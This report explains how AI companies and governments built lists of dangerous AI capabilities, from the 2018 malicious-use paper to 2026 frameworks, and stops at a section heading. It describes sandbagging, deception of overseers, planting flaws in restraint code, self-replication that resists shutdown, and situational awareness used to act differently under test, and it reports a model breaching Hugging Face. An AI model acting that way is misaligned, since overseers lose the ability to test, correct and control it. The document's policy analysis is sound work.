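# How lists of dangerous AI capabilities were made, and what they leave out

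## What a list of dangerous AI capabilities is and how it is used

A list of dangerous AI capabilities is a short inventory of things an AI model might be able to do that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The harm can come from a person misusing the model or from the model's own actions. The companies that build the most capable models, known in the industry as frontier models, publish these lists in policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google each have one. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a first version from September 2023, and governments have since written their own lists into law.

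A company tests its models for each capability on its list and states in advance what level of it would require stronger protection. Risks that aren't on the list fall under other policies or none. Anthropic, for instance, leaves them to its usage policy and its research on the social effects of AI. Those efforts can be serious, but under a framework only listed capabilities have thresholds that can hold back a release, so the way capabilities are chosen for the list affects which risks can do so.

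### From threat model to safeguard

For example, suppose someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to grow and release a known pathogen, and a new model can work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing and how to fix it.

That ability is a capability, something the model can do if a person draws it out. Propensity is what the model tends to do, such as whether the released version helps or refuses when a stranger asks. Uplift is how much the model adds to what a would-be attacker could do with the tools they already had. A threshold is the level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model that can supply a great deal of biology information may give no uplift, because a search engine would have served as well. Uplift may also be high even if the model refuses nearly every dangerous request, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

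The company begins with a threat model, which describes who acts, with what help and to what effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the example of a "novice", anyone with a basic technical background in the field, who gets expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. This help would make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. OpenAI divides the attacker's route into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, has to approve the threat model.

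Next the company turns the threat model into a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to enable someone to follow one of them. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, or when it could use connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development for those that reach Critical. It says it will halt development of Critical models until it has specified those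 safeguards.

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares the novice's chances with what the tools of 2021 would have allowed. Google uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. All of these baselines lie in the past, which is useful because a model then can't fall back below the threshold merely because a rival has released an equally capable one.

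The company does consider its rivals later, though, when it decides how much protection is enough. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must then announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Google likewise treats weak protections on a comparable public model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

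To measure what a determined attacker could get from the model, OpenAI then tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may be near a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper work, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or running studies in a real laboratory.

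No single test score decides whether a model has reached a threshold. The automated tests measure proxies, and a model that answers questions about laboratory problems well cannot necessarily help someone make a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group judges all the evidence together and can lean towards caution. OpenAI says in a second policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. "High" on a model's safety report may therefore mean only that the company could not show the model to be below High. The wording of the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026, fits this practice. OpenAI is "treating" all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, while none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement. Google adds caution at a different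 point, by setting "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before the actual threshold.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must have safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can remove whatever protections came with them. Others guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use to catch people who get past the refusals, or limiting access to people the company has reason to trust. This second kind is the one that matters for the student in the example. OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report with evidence that the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends for or against release, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee.

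A model's propensity to refuse is one of the protections against misuse. But a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, may cause harm on its own initiative, and then its propensity is the danger. A test of ability can at best show that such a model would fail if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic's policy has an entry for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act autonomously and covertly. Under the policy, the argument that such a system is safe may at first rest mostly on what it is unable to do. As models improve, the argument will probably also need evidence that the system has no tendency to deceive or sabotage, together with restrictions and monitoring inside the company. Evidence about a model's tendencies is harder to get, since a model capable of deception may also be capable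 of behaving well during a test.

### OpenAI's five tests for admission

None of this explains why biology is on the list in the first place. Google says that early research pointed to its categories as the likeliest sources of serious risk. Anthropic leaves its criteria to the Risk Reports that it publishes every few months. The clearest written rule is the one in the second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025. OpenAI calls the capabilities on its main list tracked categories, and a capability qualifies if it creates a risk that passes all of five tests:

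1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new. Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
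5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The example of the student with the pathogen easily passes all five tests. The path to an outbreak has five stages, and evaluations exist for each. An outbreak could kill thousands, a novice could not have caused one in 2021, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Small changes to the example would make it fail. If the attacker were an expert who needed no help, the outcome would no longer be net new. A harm that builds up over years, and that a company or a government could still reverse along the way, fails the fifth test however many people it affects.

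The third test sets how severe a harm must be. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many harms below the bar. Anthropic sets a higher bar but doesn't define it with a number. It generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the order of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

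Unlike the others, the second test concerns how well current methods can measure a risk, not how bad the harm would be. A risk can fail it and be just as dangerous as one that passes. For example, OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons off its main list because it believes nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, even though it expects nuclear risks to be more severe than the related radiological ones. After covering the history of each category, this report examines whether tests like this one explain what the lists leave out.

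The rule is also looser than its numbered form suggests. OpenAI applies it as part of what it calls a holistic risk assessment, and if that assessment finds a real risk of severe harm, the company "may decide" to track it under the framework. People can disagree in good faith about whether a causal path is plausible or a remedy is feasible.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists several fundamental disagreements with the framework. One is that it covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong, each of which has to meet all the conditions. The objection is persuasive, because a company can hardly write a threat model for a danger that nobody has thought of. Such a danger can't be listed until somebody thinks of it, perhaps because it has already happened.

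OpenAI has a partial answer in its research categories. These are capabilities that fail one or more of the tests but could still cause severe harm or contribute to it. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct damage but could undermine the safeguards on which everything else depends. The 2025 framework has five of them:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
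- sandbagging, when a model performs differently in a safety test from how it performs in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in the code meant to restrain it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For each research category, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, improving measurement and publishing summaries of its findings where it can. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may recommend changes to the framework, including moving a category to the main list. Some research categories already affect releases. A model that is High in any tracked category may also need a report on safeguards against misalignment if it is capable of long-range autonomy. If a model sandbags, its testers must find a way around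 the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The research categories therefore partly address the complaint about measurability, but they don't cover dangers that nobody has named.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the five tests. Meta first names a catastrophe it wants to prevent, then describes the scenarios that could cause it, and then asks what a model would have to contribute for a scenario to succeed. OpenAI's requirement of a causal path and Google's method of deriving thresholds work in much the same way. Working backwards from a catastrophe keeps a list short and ties every entry to a concrete outcome. But a capability is included only if someone has already imagined the catastrophe it could lead to, and there is no obvious place for one that contributes to many harms that each fall short of catastrophe.

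### What the lists contain

OpenAI now keeps two lists, one in its *Preparedness Framework* and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published the second in May 2026 to show how it meets its duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares both lists with the current policies of Anthropic and Google. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

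| Document | Main entries | Lower-tier or exploratory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains, with AI research tested first | None |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five research categories: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
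| Google, framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Harmful manipulation (exploratory); a lower CBRN level for significant but not severe harm; stealth and situational awareness, as an early sign of misalignment risk |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control | Harmful manipulation (exploratory); most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too |

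All four documents include biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research, which the *Frontier Governance Framework* places under loss of control. Anthropic's table has no entry for cyberattack, which the other three documents include. Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale and to their harm. It is on Google's list and on the one OpenAI wrote with regulators in mind, but not on the list OpenAI wrote for itself. This is partly because the regulatory document has a lower severity threshold, which covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Even in that document, OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for manipulation, and it argues that monitoring after release suits many such risks better than testing before release.

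Policies can also set very different thresholds under the same heading. For automated AI research, OpenAI's High threshold is the point where a model is worth as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold is for models to be able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. A company could cross OpenAI's threshold long before Anthropic's.

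OpenAI's April 2025 entry is likely to change soon. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which goes back to 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that would build on the framework and go beyond it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still using version 2 that month, when it assessed Astra against the two conditions for Critical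 that it had written in 2025.

### What a threshold now commits a company to

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy worked much like the sequence described above and ended in a firm promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the meaning of every threshold on the list. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The thresholds guide both, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

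In cases like the student with the pathogen, the industry-wide recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

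Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but says it looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, in which case it will match or exceed their standard. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. It therefore makes no promise to stop in a close race against at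 least one careless rival, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. The argument about collective action may well be right, but following it leaves no commitment in the case where an outsider would most want one.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which has to cover at least the threats on its list, discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. A separate roadmap sets public goals for its protections, but Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

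Google similarly says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field adopts them. OpenAI's version 2 keeps the strictest written rule, which requires a halt at Critical capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached Critical capability in August 2026, OpenAI paused a significant number of workloads and put its largest planned training run on hold, but some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter security.

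## The first lists, 2018 to 2024

Almost everything on today's lists appears in a few documents from 2023. Several of the people behind those documents had been working on the question since 2018, often together, and their earlier lists were quite different.

### Forerunners

In February 2018, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm, and sorted the threats by what an attacker would target. Digital security included automated hacking and phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money. Physical security included drone attacks, and political security included surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video. None of the three headings was specific to biological weapons. The authors were thinking of many separate AI programs, most of them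 built for a single purpose, so they didn't list abilities to look for in one general model.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, online abuse and spam, so it released only a small version at first. All of these harms would come from producing plausible text cheaply, which was almost the only thing GPT-2 could do. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger.

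The broadest of the early lists came from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a taxonomy of 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as fraud, disinformation and help with code for cyberattacks or weapons
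- harms to people who talk with a chatbot, for instance because they take it for something human and trust it too much
- effects on jobs, on the environment and on who gets the benefits

Weidinger and colleagues set no minimum severity for their list, which includes both a model that works less well for speakers of some languages and one that helps with a cyberattack.

### Twelve risk areas for GPT-4

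OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in March 2023, was nearly as broad. It covers 12 risk areas. Five would fit, or nearly fit, on a current list: weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation, "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power, and interactions with other systems. The rest are hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful content, bias, privacy, economic impacts, overreliance, and acceleration, meaning a race between developers that lowers safety standards.

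OpenAI says it chose these areas by guessing where the risks were highest, testing there and adjusting as it went. It picked some because earlier models had already caused problems there, citing DeepMind's taxonomy, and others because users had shown growing interest in them. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including fairness, law, education, healthcare, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk.

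OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in this method. Most of the experts had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its way of finding them probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This is unusually direct evidence about how a list was made, because it comes from the company that made it.

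But past problems don't explain the whole list. OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. No model had done this, and OpenAI called the risk speculative. OpenAI seems to have included the test because researchers had argued in detail that this behavior would be very serious, since a system does better at most goals if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

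### The nine capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) came out two months after GPT-4 and contains the list that most resembles the later ones. Its 21 authors came from 12 institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ARC. Five had worked on the 2018 report and two on DeepMind's taxonomy. The authors had discussed the paper at an online session in February 2023, and they thank the participants of a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities held the same month.

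Researchers already had tests for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text, but very few for risks on the largest scale. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed adding tests for "extreme" risks. They counted a risk as extreme if it involved damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption included a war between states, widespread loss of power by the public and its institutions, and "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse".

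They named nine capabilities:

- **Cyber-offence.** The model finds flaws in computer systems, writes code to exploit them and works inside a network without detection. As a coding assistant, it could also plant subtle bugs for later use.
- **Deception.** It constructs believable lies, predicts their effect, keeps track of what it has to hide and can pass for a human.
- **Persuasion and manipulation.** It shapes what people believe, even towards falsehoods, and gets them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical ones.
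- **Political strategy.** It can do the planning that someone would need to gain and use political influence among many competing actors.
- **Weapons acquisition.** It gains access to existing weapons or helps to build new ones, for example with usable instructions for a biological weapon or a discovery that makes a new kind possible.
- **Long-horizon planning.** It makes plans with many dependent steps, adapts them when something goes wrong and can do so in unfamiliar settings.
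- **AI development.** It builds new AI systems that have dangerous capabilities, adapts existing ones, or makes the people doing such work much more productive.
- **Situational awareness.** It knows that it is a model and can tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, which would let it behave differently in each.
- **Self-proliferation.** It escapes from the computers it runs on, evades monitoring, earns money and uses the money to rent computing power and run other AI systems.

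The authors chose these nine capabilities for two main reasons. Most are useful for exerting influence or threatening someone's security, and some, such as situational awareness, would help a misaligned system escape human oversight. They left out abilities such as browsing the internet or understanding text, which matter for both purposes but are also useful for nearly everything else. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities, and noted that a user or another AI system could supply one that the model lacked. A model could therefore be dangerous even if it fell short on each capability considered separately.

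Shevlane and colleagues called the list non-exhaustive and warned that nobody can anticipate every route to an extreme risk. They didn't rank the nine capabilities or estimate how likely any of them was to cause a disaster. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result is a reason to take extreme risks seriously, but it isn't evidence for or against including a particular capability, such as political strategy, on the list.

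The paper also leaves out two kinds of risk that its authors considered important. Structural risks depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, and testing a model reveals little about those forces. Risks from incompetence arise when a model does an important job badly, and the authors thought existing tests of accuracy and reliability would serve best there. Neither reason depends on how large the harm might be. Both make sense in a paper that had to explain what a new kind of test was good for. They are weaker reasons for leaving a risk out of a policy for deciding whether to release a model, and companies soon built such policies around lists of this kind.

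### From research to policy

The first government document of the year still mixed the two kinds of risk. In July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For new models more powerful than any then available, they promised to use red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and to give significant attention to five areas:

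- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- self-replication
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Recent demonstrations supported two of these. Commenting on the commitments for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers pointed to a GPT-4-powered system that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments, and to models trained on code that could help find security flaws. For self-replication, there was only ARC's test, which GPT-4 had failed. Persuasion was not listed, even though OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas.

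In September, Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, Anthropic's latest model, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse (Anthropic named CBRN weapons and cyberattacks) or showed early signs that it could replicate on its own. The policy mentioned automated AI research only in a guess about level 4.

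Anthropic said it had concentrated on the catastrophes it thought "most likely to arise first" and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. The first company framework thus openly selected risks partly by how easy they were to measure, a year and a half before OpenAI made this one of five formal criteria. Anthropic also changed what counted as severe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had set the bar at tens of thousands of deaths. Anthropic lowered it to thousands, but required that a model cause the damage directly. It wrote that "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect part were important but outside the policy. It also dropped the paper's second way of qualifying, disruption of the social and political order, which had been the most natural route onto the list for persuasion and political strategy.

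Anthropic credited the idea of such a policy to Paul Christiano, one of the 21 authors, and to ARC's evaluations team. ARC specialised in testing for replication and helped Anthropic develop its tests, which may partly explain why such a speculative risk was one of only two routes to level 3. The influence lasted into the following year. IAPS, a think tank, compared company policies with government guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. *Responsible Scaling* notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 had separate tests for replication, biology and cyber. It adds that the threshold for replication, passing at least half of a set of tasks, is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

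President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers large general models that are very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of these tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

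Developers of such models had to report their red-teaming results to the government. Until official guidance was ready, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These correspond closely to four of the five areas from July, leaving out societal risk. The order dealt at length with discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and consumer protection, but as matters for federal agencies and existing law. In July, companies had promised to test for both bias and bioweapons, but the October order put the two in separate parts of the government's policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

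The UK government published a broader list in October 2023, ahead of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* covers the most capable general-purpose models and groups their risks under three headings. Societal harms include damage to the information environment, labour market disruption and bias. Misuse includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Under loss of control, the government describes how people might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they can't easily take them back, and how a system might actively work to reduce human control. It names manipulation, cyber-offence and autonomous replication as the capabilities that would help such a system.

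The breadth may reflect who reviewed the paper. The expert panel included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, another of the 21 authors. It also included William Isaac, who had worked on DeepMind's taxonomy, Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's research on the staged release of GPT-2, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI. The panel only commented on the draft, and the government stressed that the paper didn't represent the members' views. For a companion paper on future risks, GO-Science, the government's science office, drew on more than 50 experts between April and September.

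The summit, on 1 and 2 November, spent more time on extreme risks than on others. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first three roundtables covered the misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances, and loss of control, and the fourth covered the effects of AI on society. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation.

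### The first lists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In a statement for the summit, OpenAI (2023) said it was developing a Preparedness Framework. The beta version (OpenAI, 2023), published on 18 December, listed four categories to track: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The company wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It admitted that the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

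OpenAI chose this grouping partly for practical reasons. Separate categories let it test a version of the model tuned for each kind of misuse, assign specialists to each area and design safeguards that didn't restrict everything else. It also wanted a fairly short list, and said it had made some of the groupings for efficiency. Nine months earlier it had published 12 risk areas for GPT-4, including bias and hallucination, which other teams now handled.

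Grouping risks for convenience combined abilities that a model can have separately. OpenAI put its tests for deception under persuasion, where the thresholds describe how well a model can change people's minds. A model that deceives its testers doesn't fit well there, since it only needs to hide what it can do. Replication and automated AI research both went under autonomy, though a model could be excellent at research and unable to keep itself running outside the company's computers. OpenAI separated these risks again in 2025.

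Google DeepMind tested for dangerous capabilities before it had a framework. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, takes its definition of dangerous capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues. The testers gave the models hacking challenges and tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves, and studied whether the models could persuade or deceive volunteers in conversation. They also asked the models 50 adversarial questions on each of biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and more than 360 on chemical hazards.

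The framework that Google DeepMind (2024) published in May 2024 was narrower than this, with seven thresholds in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It did not include persuasion. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks were candidates for a later version, although the company said it already had tests for them, so having a usable test was evidently not enough to put a risk on the list. The only reason Google DeepMind gave for choosing the four domains was the early research that Google still cites, and the company did not describe that research in the framework.

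The framework also left for later the danger that a model might act against people on its own initiative. Even its autonomy domain is about the *misuse* of models that can act independently. The company said the framework drew on a wider discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling", a term the UK government used in its guidance to companies before the Bletchley summit. Allan Dafoe, last author on *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, helped introduce the framework on the company's blog.

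### What happened to the nine capabilities

The table compares the 2023 list with six later documents. "Kept" means the later document has a clear equivalent, and "merged" means it includes the capability in a broader entry. "Dropped" means the capability has no entry, even if the text mentions it in passing. Most of these documents don't cite the list directly, so "dropped" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considered the capability and rejected it.

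| Capability | White House, July 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | US order, October 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Deception | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, for evading human control | Merged into manipulation | Merged into persuasion | Dropped |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
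| Political strategy | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Weapons acquisition | Kept, without nuclear | Kept, as CBRN | Kept, as CBRN | Kept, as biological and chemical | Kept, as CBRN | Kept, as biological only |
| Long-horizon planning | Dropped | Merged into autonomy | Dropped | Dropped | Merged into autonomy | Merged into autonomy |
| AI development | Dropped | Deferred to level 4 | Dropped | Dropped | Merged into autonomy | Kept |
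| Situational awareness | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Self-proliferation | Kept | Kept | Kept in the reporting rule only | Kept | Merged into autonomy | Kept, as autonomy |

All six documents cover cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation in some form, but only cyber-offence and weapons acquisition have a clear, separate entry in each. Both have an obvious attacker and an established profession that a company can hire from, and by mid-2023 both had demonstrations that a policymaker could understand. Self-proliferation was covered almost as well without any demonstration, which suggests that the backing of a specialist organisation with a ready-made test also mattered a lot.

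Political strategy and situational awareness have no entry in any of the six, and none of the documents explains why. Political strategy may have been left out for lack of a good test. The 2023 paper offered high scores in forecasting competitions as one sign of political skill, but they are weak evidence that someone could seize power. Situational awareness may have been left out because the lists cover ways to cause a catastrophe, and it does no damage by itself. It matters because it could invalidate the tests for everything else.

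### Why social harms went elsewhere

The 2021 taxonomy centred on bias, misinformation and harm to users, but by the end of 2023 the company frameworks had mostly left these to other policies. The companies presented this as a division of labour. Anthropic called its policy complementary to its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity, and OpenAI described its framework as one part of a larger approach. The researchers who proposed tests for extreme risks likewise wanted to keep the older tests and add to them.

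Another argument for the separation is that thresholds are useful for dangers that today's models don't yet pose but the next one might. Every language model already has some bias, so a company can't wait for bias to appear and then add safeguards. Addressing bias takes continuous work on the product, and ordinary usage policies, monitoring and anti-discrimination law are arguably better suited to that than thresholds.

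Critics thought the separation had more to do with power. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models two years earlier, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems. They argued that identifiable companies were already causing harm by exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands, and that talk of powerful future minds made it harder to see who was responsible.

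Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and civil-rights groups, told the British prime minister that it had marginalised the people most affected by AI, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled by one. In London on the summit's first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence, but asked whether it isn't also existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The UK government recorded the objection that a focus on loss of control distracts from present harms. It also suggested that the two sides had more in common than they thought, because a biased model is behaving in a way its developers didn't intend, which is a kind of alignment problem.

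The charge that talk of existential risk is a distraction can mean that when people worry more about existential risk, they worry less about AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

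The other meaning is that institutions act more strongly on one kind of risk than the other, and here the critics have a stronger case. The first frameworks set conditions on training or release for the listed capabilities, but not for bias or misinformation. The US order required developers to report tests for self-replication, which no model could do, but required no comparable report on discrimination, which OpenAI had already found in GPT-4. None of these documents gives a budget or headcount, so they don't show whether the companies also spent less on addressing social harms.

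Persuasion is the hardest capability to place in the division of labour because it belongs on both sides. It was a concern in the 2018 report, the GPT-2 release and DeepMind's taxonomy, and it was also one of the nine extreme capabilities. A model that slightly changes a million people's beliefs causes social harm, and a model that swings an election might cause catastrophic harm. In the first frameworks, OpenAI gave persuasion its own category, Anthropic treated misinformation as work for other teams, and Google DeepMind left persuasion out.

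## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Biological weapons were added to the lists much more easily than persuasion was. Every company framework of 2023 and 2024 covered them. Anthropic and OpenAI grouped them with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a grouping much older than AI policy. Both companies have since split up that group, while Google, which began with biology alone, now lists all four.

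### An old group of four

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable effects. Armies used much the same group, which they called NBC (nuclear, biological and chemical) and later CBRN, after adding radiological weapons. The grouping is useful for defence, because soldiers and emergency crews need similar detectors, protective suits and decontamination drills for all four. Arms control has mostly dealt with them separately, through the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

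By 2001 the label "CBRN" had spread to research on terrorism. M. J. Powers published a study that year on deterring CBRN terrorism, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it in an analysis of who might misuse freely downloadable AI models.

The category of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons groups together weapons with similar effects, but an AI company needs to know how much a lack of knowledge stops people from making them. That differs greatly between a virus and a nuclear bomb.

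### Why biology came first

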